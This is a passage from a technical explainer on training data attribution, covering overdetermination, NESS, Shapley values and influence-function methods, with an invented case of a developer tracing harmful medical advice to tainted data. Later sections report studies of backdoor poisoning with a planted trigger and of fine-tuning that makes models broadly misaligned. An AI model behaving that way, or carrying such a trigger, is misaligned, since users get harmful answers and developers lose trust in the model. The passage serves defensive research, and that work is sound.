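Suppose the pretraining text in the invented example includes a set of old forum posts full of similar bad advice. The developer trains models with every combination of the two sources and gets these average rates:

| Sources included with the rest of the data | Harmful advice |
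|---|---|
| The 6,000 answers and the forum posts | 20% |
| The forum posts only | 19% |
| The 6,000 answers only | 19% |
| Neither | 1% |

Removing both the answers and the posts lowers the rate by 19 points, but removing either alone lowers it by one point. If the developer removes them one at a time, each seems to make almost no difference, and the developer could clear both. That would leave 17 of the 19 points unexplained.

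This is overdetermination, where each source is enough to produce nearly the whole result, so removing either one changes almost nothing. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses the standard legal example, in which two campers each fail to put out a campfire. The fires merge and burn down a hunting lodge that either would have destroyed alone. Under a but-for test, neither camper caused the loss, so the owner of the lodge gets no compensation.

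The problem in the model's case arises partly because the developer listed only the 6,000 answers as tainted, which left the forum posts in C. With the data divided that way, the effect of T is one point. If the posts are harmful too, they belong in T, and the effect becomes 19 points. *Nix* required a lawful alternative route, so a second illegal search could not have made the evidence from the first admissible. Similarly, a second harmful source can't show that clean data would have produced the behaviour.

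Many small contributions can also overdetermine an outcome, even if none is sufficient alone. Ferey and Dehez quote a hypothetical in which lung cancer requires 100 units of asbestos exposure and 21 defendants each contribute five. The total is 105, so each defendant can truthfully say that the plaintiff would have become ill without his share. OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4o suggest that training examples could work the same way, since a small share of bad examples caused no misalignment but a larger share did. If a behaviour appears only above some threshold and the data is well past it, removing any single example won't remove the behaviour. A developer who tested all 6,000 answers one by one could then conclude that none of them caused it.

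How often this happens in training is unclear. Wright and Puppe say that overdetermined cases are not rare in law. For language models, *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open a version of this question, whether a second fiction dataset is worth less once the first is in the training data. There is better evidence of redundancy inside trained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers disabled part of a network and its behaviour persisted because other pathways compensated. This evidence is only suggestive, because it concerns a model's components and not its data. But web text is very repetitive, and it would be surprising if bad advice came from just one place.

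### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Tort lawyers, who deal with compensation for injuries, have a test for such cases. Richard Wright proposed it in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and called it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) states that an event is a cause of a result under this test if it belongs to some set of events that all occurred and were together enough for the result, but would not have been enough without that event.

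NESS is a yes-or-no test, so the developer first has to set a threshold, such as "harmful advice in at least 15% of responses". A model trained on all the data except the forum posts gives harmful advice in 19% of responses, so that data is enough to meet the threshold. If the 6,000 answers are also removed, the rate is 1%, so the answers are a cause. By the same reasoning, the posts are a cause too.

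Under this test, it doesn't matter whether the developer would have bought an equally bad set of answers if it had not had these. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) analyses a case with this structure and treats the backup plan as irrelevant, since the actual event was still a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

This result depends on the 15% line, however. If the developer draws it at 19.5% instead, neither source is enough alone to reach it, and both become ordinary but-for causes. Wright and Puppe criticise lawyers who rescue the but-for test by describing the injury in more detail, for instance as destruction "by two fires", because almost anything can become a cause once it is part of the description. A developer who picks the line after seeing the rates can change what counts as a cause in much the same way.

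Halpern objects that the NESS test never defines "sufficient". In his example, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. David caused the death, but the poison and the drinking look sufficient for it, which would make Claire a cause too. Wright answers that poison causes a death only if the victim is still alive when it takes effect. Halpern doesn't see how this helps, since Pamela dies either way.

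For a model, a set of training data can be called "sufficient" if training on it pushes the rate past the line. This definition makes NESS usable, but it repeats the mistake about Claire, because Pamela also dies in a rerun without David. If a checkpoint from before fine-tuning already gave harmful advice 19% of the time, the 6,000 answers may have been like a fire that reached a house after it had burned down. The four rates in the table would be the same if both sources had worked together, so the developer would need records from the original run to tell the two cases apart.

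NESS can also yield too many causes. Suppose a proposal needs 2N votes, and one voter casts 2N in favour while another casts N. Wright would count both voters as causes by describing the larger contribution as "at least N" and adding the smaller one to reach 2N. Puppe, his co-author, disagrees. Applied to web text, Wright's version could count nearly every piece of bad advice in a model's training data as a cause. Wright and Puppe concede that the test may be too complex to apply directly, and note that courts generally decline, on other grounds, to impose liability for trivial contributions.

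### Sharing out the blame

A developer may want to know how much each source contributed. Halpern describes a simple measure, called responsibility, that he and Hana Chockler proposed. An event's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes that would make the event decisive. In an election won 11–0, five other votes must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. In the model's case, removing the forum posts is the one change needed to make the 6,000 answers decisive, so their responsibility is 1/2.

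The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, uses the actual rates. It averages how much each source raises the rate when it is added, across every possible order of adding the sources. If the 6,000 answers are added first, they raise the rate from 1% to 19%, which is 18 points. If they are added second, they raise it from 19% to 20%, which is one point. The average is 9.5 points. The posts also get 9.5, and the two shares add up to the full 19-point increase.

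Shares needn't be equal. In an example from Ferey and Dehez, three firms pour 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a pond where 75 units kill the fish. Only the first firm is a but-for cause, because the other two can't reach 75 without it. The Shapley value assigns it two thirds of the damage and each of the others one sixth.

A Shapley share divides blame but doesn't predict the effect of removing data. Deleting the 6,000 answers would lower the rate by one point, although their share is 9.5. The shares also shrink as copies are added. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a developer trains on a dataset plus an exact copy, the original's total share falls by half. The paper raises the concern that someone could use this to take money from the people who created the data. With harmful data, it would reduce the blame assigned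 to each source. If there were four equivalent sources of bad advice instead of two, and the total effect were still 19 points, each share would be 4.75. A rule that cleared any source below five points would repeat the earlier mistake by clearing all four.

Zheng and colleagues propose counting original data first and giving copies credit only for what they add. That makes sense when everyone knows which data is the copy. Here, putting the forum posts first gives them 18 points and the 6,000 answers one point, and putting the answers first reverses those scores. A developer who wanted to clear the answers could therefore do so just by putting the forum posts first.

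An exact calculation also requires a lot of computation. It needs a result for every subset of the data, and *Local Shapley* (2026) notes that each result means training a model. For 120,000 examples, the number of subsets has more than 36,000 digits. Sorting the examples into ten groups reduces the number of subsets to 1,024, which would take 5,120 training runs with five seeds per subset. If each run repeated only the later stages of Olmo 3's training, which took nine days, running them one after another would take about 126 years.

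Researchers therefore use approximations. *Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) works with groups of similar examples and retrains on only a sample of the combinations. For image-generating models, *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) treats each contributor, such as an artist, as a unit and replaces retraining with a proxy that needs less computation. Wang, Mittal and colleagues add that scores from retraining can be highly unstable when training involves randomness. Their method follows a single training run, estimates how much each example used at each step changed the model's error on a chosen test text, and adds up the estimates. On the small language model GPT-2, it needed little more computation than ordinary training.

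That method measures the data's effect in the actual training run, so it could help with the case of the house that had already burned down. It can't show inevitable discovery, because it doesn't test whether other data would have had the same effect.

### Keeping an ability and certifying that a harm is gone

Suppose the same retraining experiment measures two behaviours. The model explains medical terms correctly 90% of the time when trained with the 6,000 answers and 89% when trained without them. It gives harmful advice 20% of the time with them and 19% without. The effect of T is one percentage point in both cases.

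The finding that the ability to write the explanations would have appeared anyway is a good argument for letting the developer keep it. The developer gained almost nothing from the bad data, and keeping the ability leaves it roughly where clean training would have put it, which is the position *Nix* aimed for. This doesn't excuse the developer for taking the data if it was stolen. The same finding about the harmful advice means that the 6,000 answers are mostly not the cause, but that doesn't help users, who still get harmful advice a fifth of the time.

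Criminal courts don't face this problem, because their tests decide whether the prosecution may keep something it wants. Tort law comes closer to facing it. Wright and Puppe describe a "no worse off" limit, under which a defendant may escape responsibility if the injury would almost certainly have happened anyway through some other condition for which nobody is responsible. An arsonist might escape responsibility if lightning would have burned the house down anyway, but not if a second arsonist would have. Wright and Puppe treat this as a limit on responsibility, separate from causation, and it doesn't undo the injury, since the house has still burned down. A developer that chose to train on the forum posts is responsible for that choice, so it could hardly use the posts to excuse the 6,000 answers.

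For a harmful behaviour, the rate itself matters most, because a model can pass all three tests while the rate stays high. If the rate is 20% both with and without T, the effect of T is near zero. A clean model that also gives harmful advice satisfies the independent source test, but that is little reason to release either model. The attenuation test can mislead in the same way, since bad advice in U could raise the rate to 20% in both groups of models and remove the difference between them.

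The two goals also require different amounts of evidence. To show that clean training can produce a useful ability, a developer needs one clean model that has it. To certify that a harmful behaviour is gone, the developer must show that no reasonable way of using the model brings it back, and a single prompt that does so can refute this. Mistakes also have different consequences, since wrongly keeping an ability gives the developer an unearned advantage, while wrongly certifying a model as safe may get someone hurt.

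Testing the effect of T is still worthwhile when the behaviour is harmful, because the developer learns whether deleting T would help. In the overdetermined case, a developer that retrains without the 6,000 answers still has a model that gives harmful advice 19% of the time. To reduce that to 1%, the developer also has to find and remove the forum posts, which nobody had listed as tainted.

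## How do influence functions estimate the effect of training data?

Measuring the effect of T by retraining takes many training runs, and for a large model even one may cost too much. Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, mostly without retraining. The best known method, the influence function, uses gradients and curvature to estimate how a model would change if an example had slightly more or less weight in training. Frank Hampel introduced it in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to neural networks in 2017.

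### Deriving the formula

Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to reduce the loss L(z, θ), which is high when the model predicts example z badly. The derivation assumes that training has found θ*, the weights with the lowest possible average loss over all n training examples.

The estimate needs two ideas from calculus, the gradient and the Hessian. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, has one entry per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. If the loss is pictured as height in a landscape, the gradient is the slope at one point. The Hessian, H, is a table of how each slope of the average loss changes as each weight changes. It measures curvature, so it is large in a narrow valley and small in a broad basin.

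Now give one example z a little extra weight, ε (the Greek letter epsilon), so that training minimises:

average loss over all n examples + ε × L(z, θ)

With ε = 0, this is the original problem. With ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing z from the training set. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, work out what happens in between. At a minimum the ground is level, so the gradient of the whole expression is zero, and it has to stay zero as ε changes. Raising ε adds a push of ∇L(z, θ*). Moving the weights changes the slope of the average loss by H times the movement. These two effects must cancel:

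H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

Here dθ/dε is the rate at which the best weights move as ε grows. Solving for it gives −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts the gradient into a movement of the weights, and the same gradient moves the minimum further where the loss curves gently than where it curves sharply.

The last step goes from the weights to the behaviour φ. Multiply the movement of each weight by the behaviour's sensitivity to that weight, and add up the results (the ᵀ below stands for this multiplying and adding):

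dφ/dε = −∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The influence of an example is therefore minus the behaviour's gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the example's gradient. Multiplying this by −1/n gives the predicted effect of removing the example.

The minus sign is needed because the gradient points in the direction that increases an example's loss, while extra weight on the example moves the model to reduce that loss. Removing the example reverses the direction, so the two minus signs cancel. Papers report different versions. Paulo and colleagues keep the minus sign, so a positive score means that more weight on the example would raise φ. Sindlinger and colleagues drop both the minus sign and the 1/n, so a positive score means that removing the example would raise φ. If φ measures harmful advice, a bad answer that increases it would get a positive score in the first convention and a negative one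 in the second, so it helps to check a paper's convention before reading its list of harmful examples.

The formula also requires φ to have a gradient. A count of harmful answers doesn't have one, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change the count. The probability that the model writes those answers does change smoothly with the weights. Paulo and colleagues had their misaligned model write ten answers to each of 44 questions and had another model score them. They then weighted each answer's gradient by its score minus the average score for that question. Subtracting the average cancels what all the answers have in common, such as being in English.

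### A case small enough to do by hand

Suppose a model is a single number, θ, which it predicts for every data point. The training data are 2, 4, 4 and 10, and the loss on a data point x is half the squared distance, ½(θ − x)². The best θ is then the mean, 5. The behaviour φ is θ itself, so its gradient is 1.

The gradient of the loss on x is θ − x, which is 5 − 10 = −5 for the last data point. The slope of the average loss rises by 1 for each unit of θ, so H = 1. The formula gives −1 × 1 × (−5) = 5, and multiplying by −1/4 gives a predicted change of −1.25 from removing the 10. The mean of 2, 4 and 4 is 3.33, so the actual change is −1.67.

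The formula underestimates the size of the change in θ because it extrapolates linearly from the full dataset, using the curvature from all four data points. Removing the 10 leaves only three points, which lowers the curvature to ¾, so the actual change is −1.25 ÷ ¾ = −1.67.

For a group, the standard method adds up the scores of its members:

| Removed | Actual change in the mean | Change predicted by influence |
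|---|---|---|
| The 10 | −1.67 | −1.25 |
| One 4 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| The 10 and one 4 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

The prediction misses a quarter of the true change when one data point is removed and half of it when two are. Part of the error for two points comes from the 4. While the 10 is present, the mean is 5, so removing the 4 raises it. Once the 10 is removed, the mean is 3.33, so removing the 4 lowers it by 0.33. The sum of the two influence scores still counts removing the 4 as +0.25. An influence score describes the effect of removing one example while all the others stay, but the examples in a tainted set are removed together.

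*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo et al., 2026) describes the general version of this problem. Adding up scores leaves out the curvature that the removed examples contributed and hides opposing effects within the group. A total near zero could mean that 6,000 bad answers each did almost nothing, or that half of them made harmful advice much more likely and the other half made it less likely. A developer would want to know which, since the half that made it more likely might still be worth removing on its own.

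Removing k of n data points changes a mean by n/(n − k) times the amount an influence function predicts. If 6,000 of 120,000 examples are removed, that factor is 120/114, so the true change is only about 5% larger than the prediction. The error can be larger for a language model, because its response to removing data can be much less linear.

### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. For the larger Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights, it has about 10²¹ entries, which makes it far too large to store, let alone invert. Every practical method for language models therefore replaces H with something smaller.

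Gradients are also large, and there is one for each training example. Sindlinger and colleagues use random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers. This roughly preserves the products between gradients, so the developer can store one short list per training example and reuse it for every behaviour.

The simplest choice is to leave out curvature. Gradient similarity scores a training example by how closely its gradient aligns with the behaviour's gradient. TracIn, an older method, adds up the dot products of these gradients over checkpoints saved during training, giving more weight to checkpoints where the training steps were larger. Sindlinger and colleagues used only the final checkpoint.

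TrackStar roughly corrects for curvature by measuring which directions are common among the compressed gradients of both the training examples and the test texts, then scaling them down. Otherwise, a few directions shared by many texts could dominate every score. The correction takes one extra pass over the training data.

K-FAC approximates the curvature itself. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and assumes that weights in different layers don't interact. Within a layer, each example's gradient is the product of the layer's input and the error signal passed back to it. K-FAC treats these two signals as statistically independent, so it can replace the layer's curvature table with two much smaller ones. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full table would have 256 trillion entries, while the two smaller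 ones have 32 million in total. EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct K-FAC's estimate of the curvature along each direction.

The correction seems to change little. Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked training sentences almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. The rankings changed more when they handled test texts in batches and simplified those texts' gradients instead of compressing the training gradients. The resulting rankings correlated with the others at only 0.20 to 0.75. These figures are rough because they come from only 16 pairs of test sentences, but two people could both report using EK-FAC and still produce quite different rankings.

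Many of these methods also scale every gradient to the same length, so that a few examples with huge gradients don't dominate. The score then runs from −1 to 1. These scores can rank the 6,000 bad answers, but their sum isn't in percentage points, so it doesn't measure the size of T's effect.

### What the usual fixes estimate instead

The derivation assumed that training had reached a unique minimum of the loss, with the loss curving upward in every direction. These assumptions don't hold for neural networks. Many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, so "the best weights without z" may not pick out one model. The loss is also flat in some directions, so H has no inverse, and it curves downward in others. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money or because further training would make the model worse on new data. If they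 resumed training without z, some of the change in the weights would come from training longer.

The usual fixes are to use the Gauss-Newton matrix and to add a small number λ (lambda) to the curvature in every direction, which is called damping. Damping makes the inverse exist, but it also changes the estimate. In the example of the mean, λ = 0.25 raises the curvature from 1 to 1.25, and the predicted effect of removing the 10 shrinks from −1.25 to −1. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses λ to control how far the weights may move from their trained values.

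*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng et al., 2022) compared the resulting scores with actual retraining and traced the gap to five sources. Two are approximation errors, one from using a straight line and the other from solving the equation with H only approximately. The other three arise because the formula estimates something other than the result of retraining. It starts from the finished weights rather than the original ones, its damping holds the weights close to where they are, and it leaves out the effect of training longer. These three differences accounted for most of the gap on every neural network tested.

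The quantity that the fixed formula estimates is called the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. To compute it directly, a researcher takes the finished model and adjusts its weights so that it does worse on the training example z, with one penalty for changing the model's predictions on the training data and another for moving the weights far.

Bae and colleagues deleted one random example at a time from a set of handwritten digits, 20 times for each of five small networks. For the simplest network, influence scores had a correlation of −0.55 with retraining from the start, 0.22 with further training from the finished weights, and 0.98 with the PBRF. Across all five networks, the correlation with the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. Deleting one random example hardly changes a network, so noise may explain some of the poor match with retraining.

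*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used the same damped Gauss-Newton approximation, so its scores also estimate the PBRF. Choi and colleagues developed a correction for groups that restores some of the missing curvature. It was more accurate than summing individual scores on small image models, but they also measured accuracy against the PBRF, so the result doesn't show that the correction predicts the effect of retraining.

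This may not matter much for finding suspicious examples, and Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF works well for spotting mislabelled data. It matters much more for inevitable discovery, which depends on what the developer would have ended up with after training without T from the beginning. The PBRF instead starts with a model that has already learned from T and lets it change only slightly. Their experiments also give a reason for caution about groups of examples. As they removed a larger share of the data, the error from the straight-line approximation rose sharply, and so did the gap between starting from the finished weights and starting over.

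### Following the training run step by step

Another approach, called unrolled differentiation, differentiates the training process itself and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. Training is a long series of updates, each of which moves the weights a short distance down the gradient of the loss on a few examples. A researcher can multiply the loss on z by 1 + ε in every update that uses z, then calculate how a small change in ε would affect the final weights through all the later updates.

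Later training can remove most of an earlier example's effect on the weights in some directions and almost none of it in others. Suppose each update subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from the weights, and training on one example has shifted them slightly. In a direction where the loss has curvature 1, 90% of the shift remains after each later update, so about 12% remains after 20 updates. In a direction with curvature 0.01, 99.9% remains after each update, so about 98% remains after 20.

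The ordinary influence function ignores when each example appeared in training. If a developer trained a model on one dataset and then on another, the formula treats the final weights as optimal for both datasets combined, although the model may have forgotten part of the first. Exact unrolling accounts for the order correctly, but it needs every intermediate state of the training run, which is far too much to store for a large model.

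Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, offer a compromise called SOURCE. It divides the training run into segments, which can match stages such as pretraining and fine-tuning, and assumes that the gradients and curvature stay steady within each one. The researchers needed only six checkpoints. When they removed groups of examples and retrained, SOURCE predicted the results better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had gone through several stages. Its drawback is that it relies on the assumption of steadiness. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adds that SOURCE also treats the gradients and curvature within a segment as independent of each other.

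*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by calculating the derivative through the entire training run exactly, working backwards from the final model one update at a time. To test this, Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random sets of 1% of the training data and retrained. For an image classifier, the losses it predicted had a correlation of 0.96 with the retrained models' actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a small Google language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing.

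MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but its prediction is still a linear approximation. For the mean of 2, 4, 4 and 10, it would predict that removing the 10 changes the mean by −1.25, when the true change is −1.67. Its predictions got worse as Ilyas and Engstrom dropped more data, up to 20%. They also dropped examples at random, whereas the examples in a tainted set have something in common, which may make their joint effect harder to predict.

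Compute is another limit. Each behaviour needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Since φ can be any single number, a developer could do one calculation for the average over all the test questions, but separate answers for 44 questions would take as much compute as 132 to 220 training runs. The method also requires smooth training, meaning that small changes in the data's weights cause only small changes in the derivative. Many standard training routines don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary updates at the start were enough to fix this, but then the method can't account for the data in those updates. To use MAGIC after training, a developer would also need to reproduce the original run, including the order of the examples.

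### The average model and this particular model

No attribution method can explain the variation between runs on identical data by pointing to the data. Ilyas and Engstrom make this precise by splitting the error of a prediction into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome between runs

A better method can shrink the first part but not the second. The rates of harmful advice in the last section's five invented runs with the 6,000 bad answers had a variance of 4. Even a method that predicted their average perfectly would therefore typically be about two points off for any one model.

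Most attribution methods, including SOURCE, estimate an average over training runs, which describes what a newly trained model would probably do. MAGIC instead estimates how the data affected one particular model. It fixes the starting weights, the order of the examples and every other source of randomness, so only the data varies and the second part of the error is zero. Averaging single-model predictions over several seeds also gives an average, but an average doesn't reveal the effect on any single model.

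An inevitable discovery argument should use the average across seeds, because the developer could not have chosen a lucky seed in advance. A single run without T that happened to show the behaviour would be weak evidence of inevitability, as one volunteer's good guess about where to look would have been in *Nix*.

Attenuation concerns the actual training run, from T through later training on U to the model in use. Single-model attribution therefore suits it better, provided the method accounts for the order of training. A developer could calculate T's influence on the checkpoint before U and on the finished model, and see how much of it had gone. But each way of probing the model needs its own φ, and with MAGIC each φ adds as much computation as three to five training runs.

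Neither kind of attribution can establish an independent source, because that requires checking records of the model's lineage. A model trained on T still has T in its lineage even if every influence score is zero.

### Different questions, different rankings

Several choices change what a score means, including the choice between average and single-model attribution. Li and colleagues measured how much three other choices matter for a simple classifier of clothing images, comparing rankings on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation.

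Rankings based on the loss on a test image and on the model's raw score for the right label agreed at only 0.41. Rankings by removal and by extra weight agreed at 0.98 when the extra weight was tiny and at 0.77 when it was large. The biggest difference came from the training that follows. Rankings based on taking one training step from the finished model and on letting the model settle at a new minimum agreed at 0.04, so they were practically unrelated. These differences aren't errors in the usual sense, because each ranking measures a different effect.

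Their planted-trigger experiment from the last section shows what such choices do in practice. Of its 5,000 training examples, 500 were poisoned examples that paired the trigger with a wrong answer, 500 had the trigger in a harmless context with the right answer, and 4,000 were clean. The researchers ranked all the examples with several methods, removed the top 500 from each ranking, and retrained. These are some of the averages over three seeds, against a success rate of 80.9% before removal:

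| How Li and colleagues chose the 500 examples to remove | Share of poisoned examples removed | Trigger success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10.5% | 80.9% |
| Gradient similarity, using the model's score for the wrong answer | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| TracIn, using the loss on the whole response | 50.3% | 56.3% |
| TracIn, using the wrong answer's lead over its closest rival | 74.7% | 5.1% |
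| TracIn, using the model's score for the wrong answer | 84.3% | 5.3% |
| Removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples | 100% | 5.0% |

TracIn succeeded or mostly failed depending on which behaviour the researchers measured. Loss on the whole response is a common default measure, but most of a response is explanation, which dilutes the signal from the answer. No method ranked the poisoned examples nearly as well when the researchers used test questions without the trigger, or asked about the right answer instead of the wrong one. A developer who tries to trace a behaviour using prompts that don't elicit it will probably identify the wrong data as its source.

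Gradient similarity did badly even with a suitable behaviour. One likely reason is that it uses only the finished model. Once a model has learned an example well, the example's loss and gradient are both close to zero. TracIn also uses checkpoints from when the model was still learning the example.

The table also shows that a language model can behave very differently from a simple mean. If each poisoned example contributed equally and the effects added up, removing 22% of them would have lowered the trigger's success by about 17 percentage points, but it fell by 1.4. Removing three quarters of them worked as well as removing them all. The comparison is imperfect, because each method removed different examples and different numbers of clean ones, and results in the middle of the range varied widely between seeds. But the pattern looks like a threshold, with little change at first, then a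 steep drop, then little change again.

An influence function measures the slope at the start of that curve, where all the data is still present and the line is almost flat. Adding up slopes there would predict that removing all 500 examples has little effect, when it nearly eliminates the behaviour. The formula would fail in the same way in the overdetermined case with the old forum posts. So if a developer adds up the influence of 6,000 bad answers and gets a number near zero, the answers may still have had a large effect together. The developer can use the scores to choose which examples to remove, but still has to remove them together and retrain to measure their combined effect.

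## How far can attribution scores be trusted as evidence?

The easiest way to check an attribution method is to try it on a behaviour whose source is already known. Researchers can plant the source, as Li and colleagues did with their trigger. They can also pick something that occurs naturally in the data, train one model with it and one without, and see whether the method gives high scores to the sentences they left out.

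### Finding the sentences that made the difference

Sindlinger and colleagues took the second approach, using models with GPT-2's design. They chose four points of English grammar and a set of facts about the world. For each grammar point, they removed the training sentences that showed it, then trained one model on the whole corpus and another on the filtered corpus. Their largest corpus had 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Olmo 3's.

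They tested grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. They kept only the pairs that the full model passed and the filtered model failed, because there the removed sentences seemed to have made the difference. For each pair, they scored a sample of five million training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. Then they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences belonged to the removed set. These are the results for the largest corpus:

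| Grammar point | Pairs passed, full model | Pairs passed, filtered model | Hits in top ten, gradient similarity | Hits in top ten, TrackStar | Hits in top ten, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
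| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC did best on all four, but its hit rate ranged from 30% to 86%. Corpus size mattered mostly for words like "himself", where the methods did noticeably better on the smaller corpora.

Many of the misses were reasonable. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" isn't in the removed set for "himself", but it could still help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine words. Most of K-FAC's other choices had a similar grammatical link. The test itself may also account for some of the errors. When the researchers checked their filter for "which girls" questions by hand, only 62% of the sentences it caught were real examples. They also trained each model only once. When they removed the "himself" sentences, 354 pairs went from right to wrong, but 103 went from wrong to right, so some of the 354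 probably changed by chance.

Facts were harder to trace. For a fact such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both names and, for less common names, those that mentioned only one. No method averaged more than 35% hits in its top ten on the main corpus, or 26% on a separate corpus from Wikipedia. That is still far above chance, since a randomly chosen sentence would almost never contain both names. On Wikipedia, two thirds of K-FAC's top choices mentioned only one of the two names. About a fifth were fragments without a verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name a lot of weight in a very short text.

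The researchers compared the attribution scores with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query. As expected, BM25 found the "himself" sentences every time, since the researchers had built the removed set by searching for those same words. It matched the best attribution method on "which girls" questions but did worse than that method on the other two grammar points and on facts. The scores therefore find things that a word search misses, but a developer looking for text with obvious wording should try the word search first.

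The best attribution results were for the grammar point in "There are few cars", which depended least on the removed sentences. The 85.5% covers only the 69 pairs out of 1,000 that the model passed before the removal and failed after it. The filtered model still passed on 912 pairs. In a sample checked by hand, the filter had missed about 22% of the relevant sentences, and those may have been enough for the model to pass.

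Facts also survived the removal of matching sentences surprisingly often, so removing everything that looks responsible for a behaviour doesn't always remove the behaviour. The Wikipedia model recalled 659 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported, and the filtered model still recalled 398 of those 659. Guessing would have produced about one correct fact in 2,500. Some sentences may have escaped the filter, but Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models recalled facts without any matching sentence, perhaps by inferring them from related facts or from how common an answer is.

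### Removing the examples with the highest and lowest scores

Paulo and colleagues studied bad advice, which is closer to the developer's problem than grammar is. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, scored each piece for its influence on broad misalignment, and retrained without the highest scorers or without the lowest. They trained 12 models for each selection, with different starting points and data orders, so their averages depend less on chance than Sindlinger's single runs.

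When trained on all the bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the highest-scoring fifth of the examples lowered this rate to about 40%, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth barely changed it. If the examples had contributed equally and additively, removing a random fifth would have lowered the rate by about nine percentage points.

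The scores were informative across the whole ranking. The researchers split the examples into ten equal groups by score and trained a model on each group alone. The model trained on the top group had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than one trained on a random tenth of the examples, and the model trained on the bottom group had a rate about 20 points lower. The rates for the groups in between mostly followed the order of their scores.

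Some of the ranking makes intuitive sense. In one of the highest-scoring examples, a person returning to work is advised to explain the gap by claiming to have been undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the lowest-scoring, an engineer with 14 years of experience is advised to take a beginners' course. But another model's ratings of the examples for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence explained only part of the scores. Choosing training data by those ratings also changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence.

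Examples with low scores could still be harmful. Training on a random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of it. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% the researchers chose. Before this training, the model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time, so even the least harmful 5% raised misalignment substantially. The researchers found examples that had almost no effect only when they narrowed the selection to 1%. When they repeated the lowest-scoring 1% until the model had trained for the usual number of steps, misalignment barely rose. Repeating the highest-scoring 1% in the same way produced most of the misalignment seen with the full dataset.

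These figures seem to conflict with OpenAI's experiments on GPT-4o, in which a 5% share of bad advice caused no measurable misalignment. Both models were trained on about 300 bad examples, but GPT-4o was also trained on 5,700 good ones, while the Olmo model was trained only on bad ones. The models and tests also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the harm from a bad example depends heavily on the rest of the training set, and that a score calculated in one mixture may not hold in another.

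### Comparison with a harmfulness classifier

In one test, a classifier that detects harmful text was little help in choosing which training examples to remove. Paulo and colleagues compared their influence scores with WildGuard, an existing model that classifies questions and answers as safe or unsafe. WildGuard correctly labelled all the bad advice unsafe, so they ranked the examples by its confidence. Removing the fifth it rated most harmful made no significant difference to misalignment, and removing the fifth it rated least harmful raised misalignment only from 45% to about 47%.

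WildGuard did much better when half of the advice was good. It separated good from bad almost perfectly, scoring 0.9998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, while EK-FAC scored 0.9171. Yet removing the fifth of the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left slightly less misalignment than removing WildGuard's top fifth, even though EK-FAC's selection contained fewer bad examples. A developer who only needs to find the bad advice should probably still use the WildGuard classifier. Influence scores like EK-FAC's are more useful once the developer has found the bad advice and wants to know which pieces mattered most.

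### One model's scores on another model

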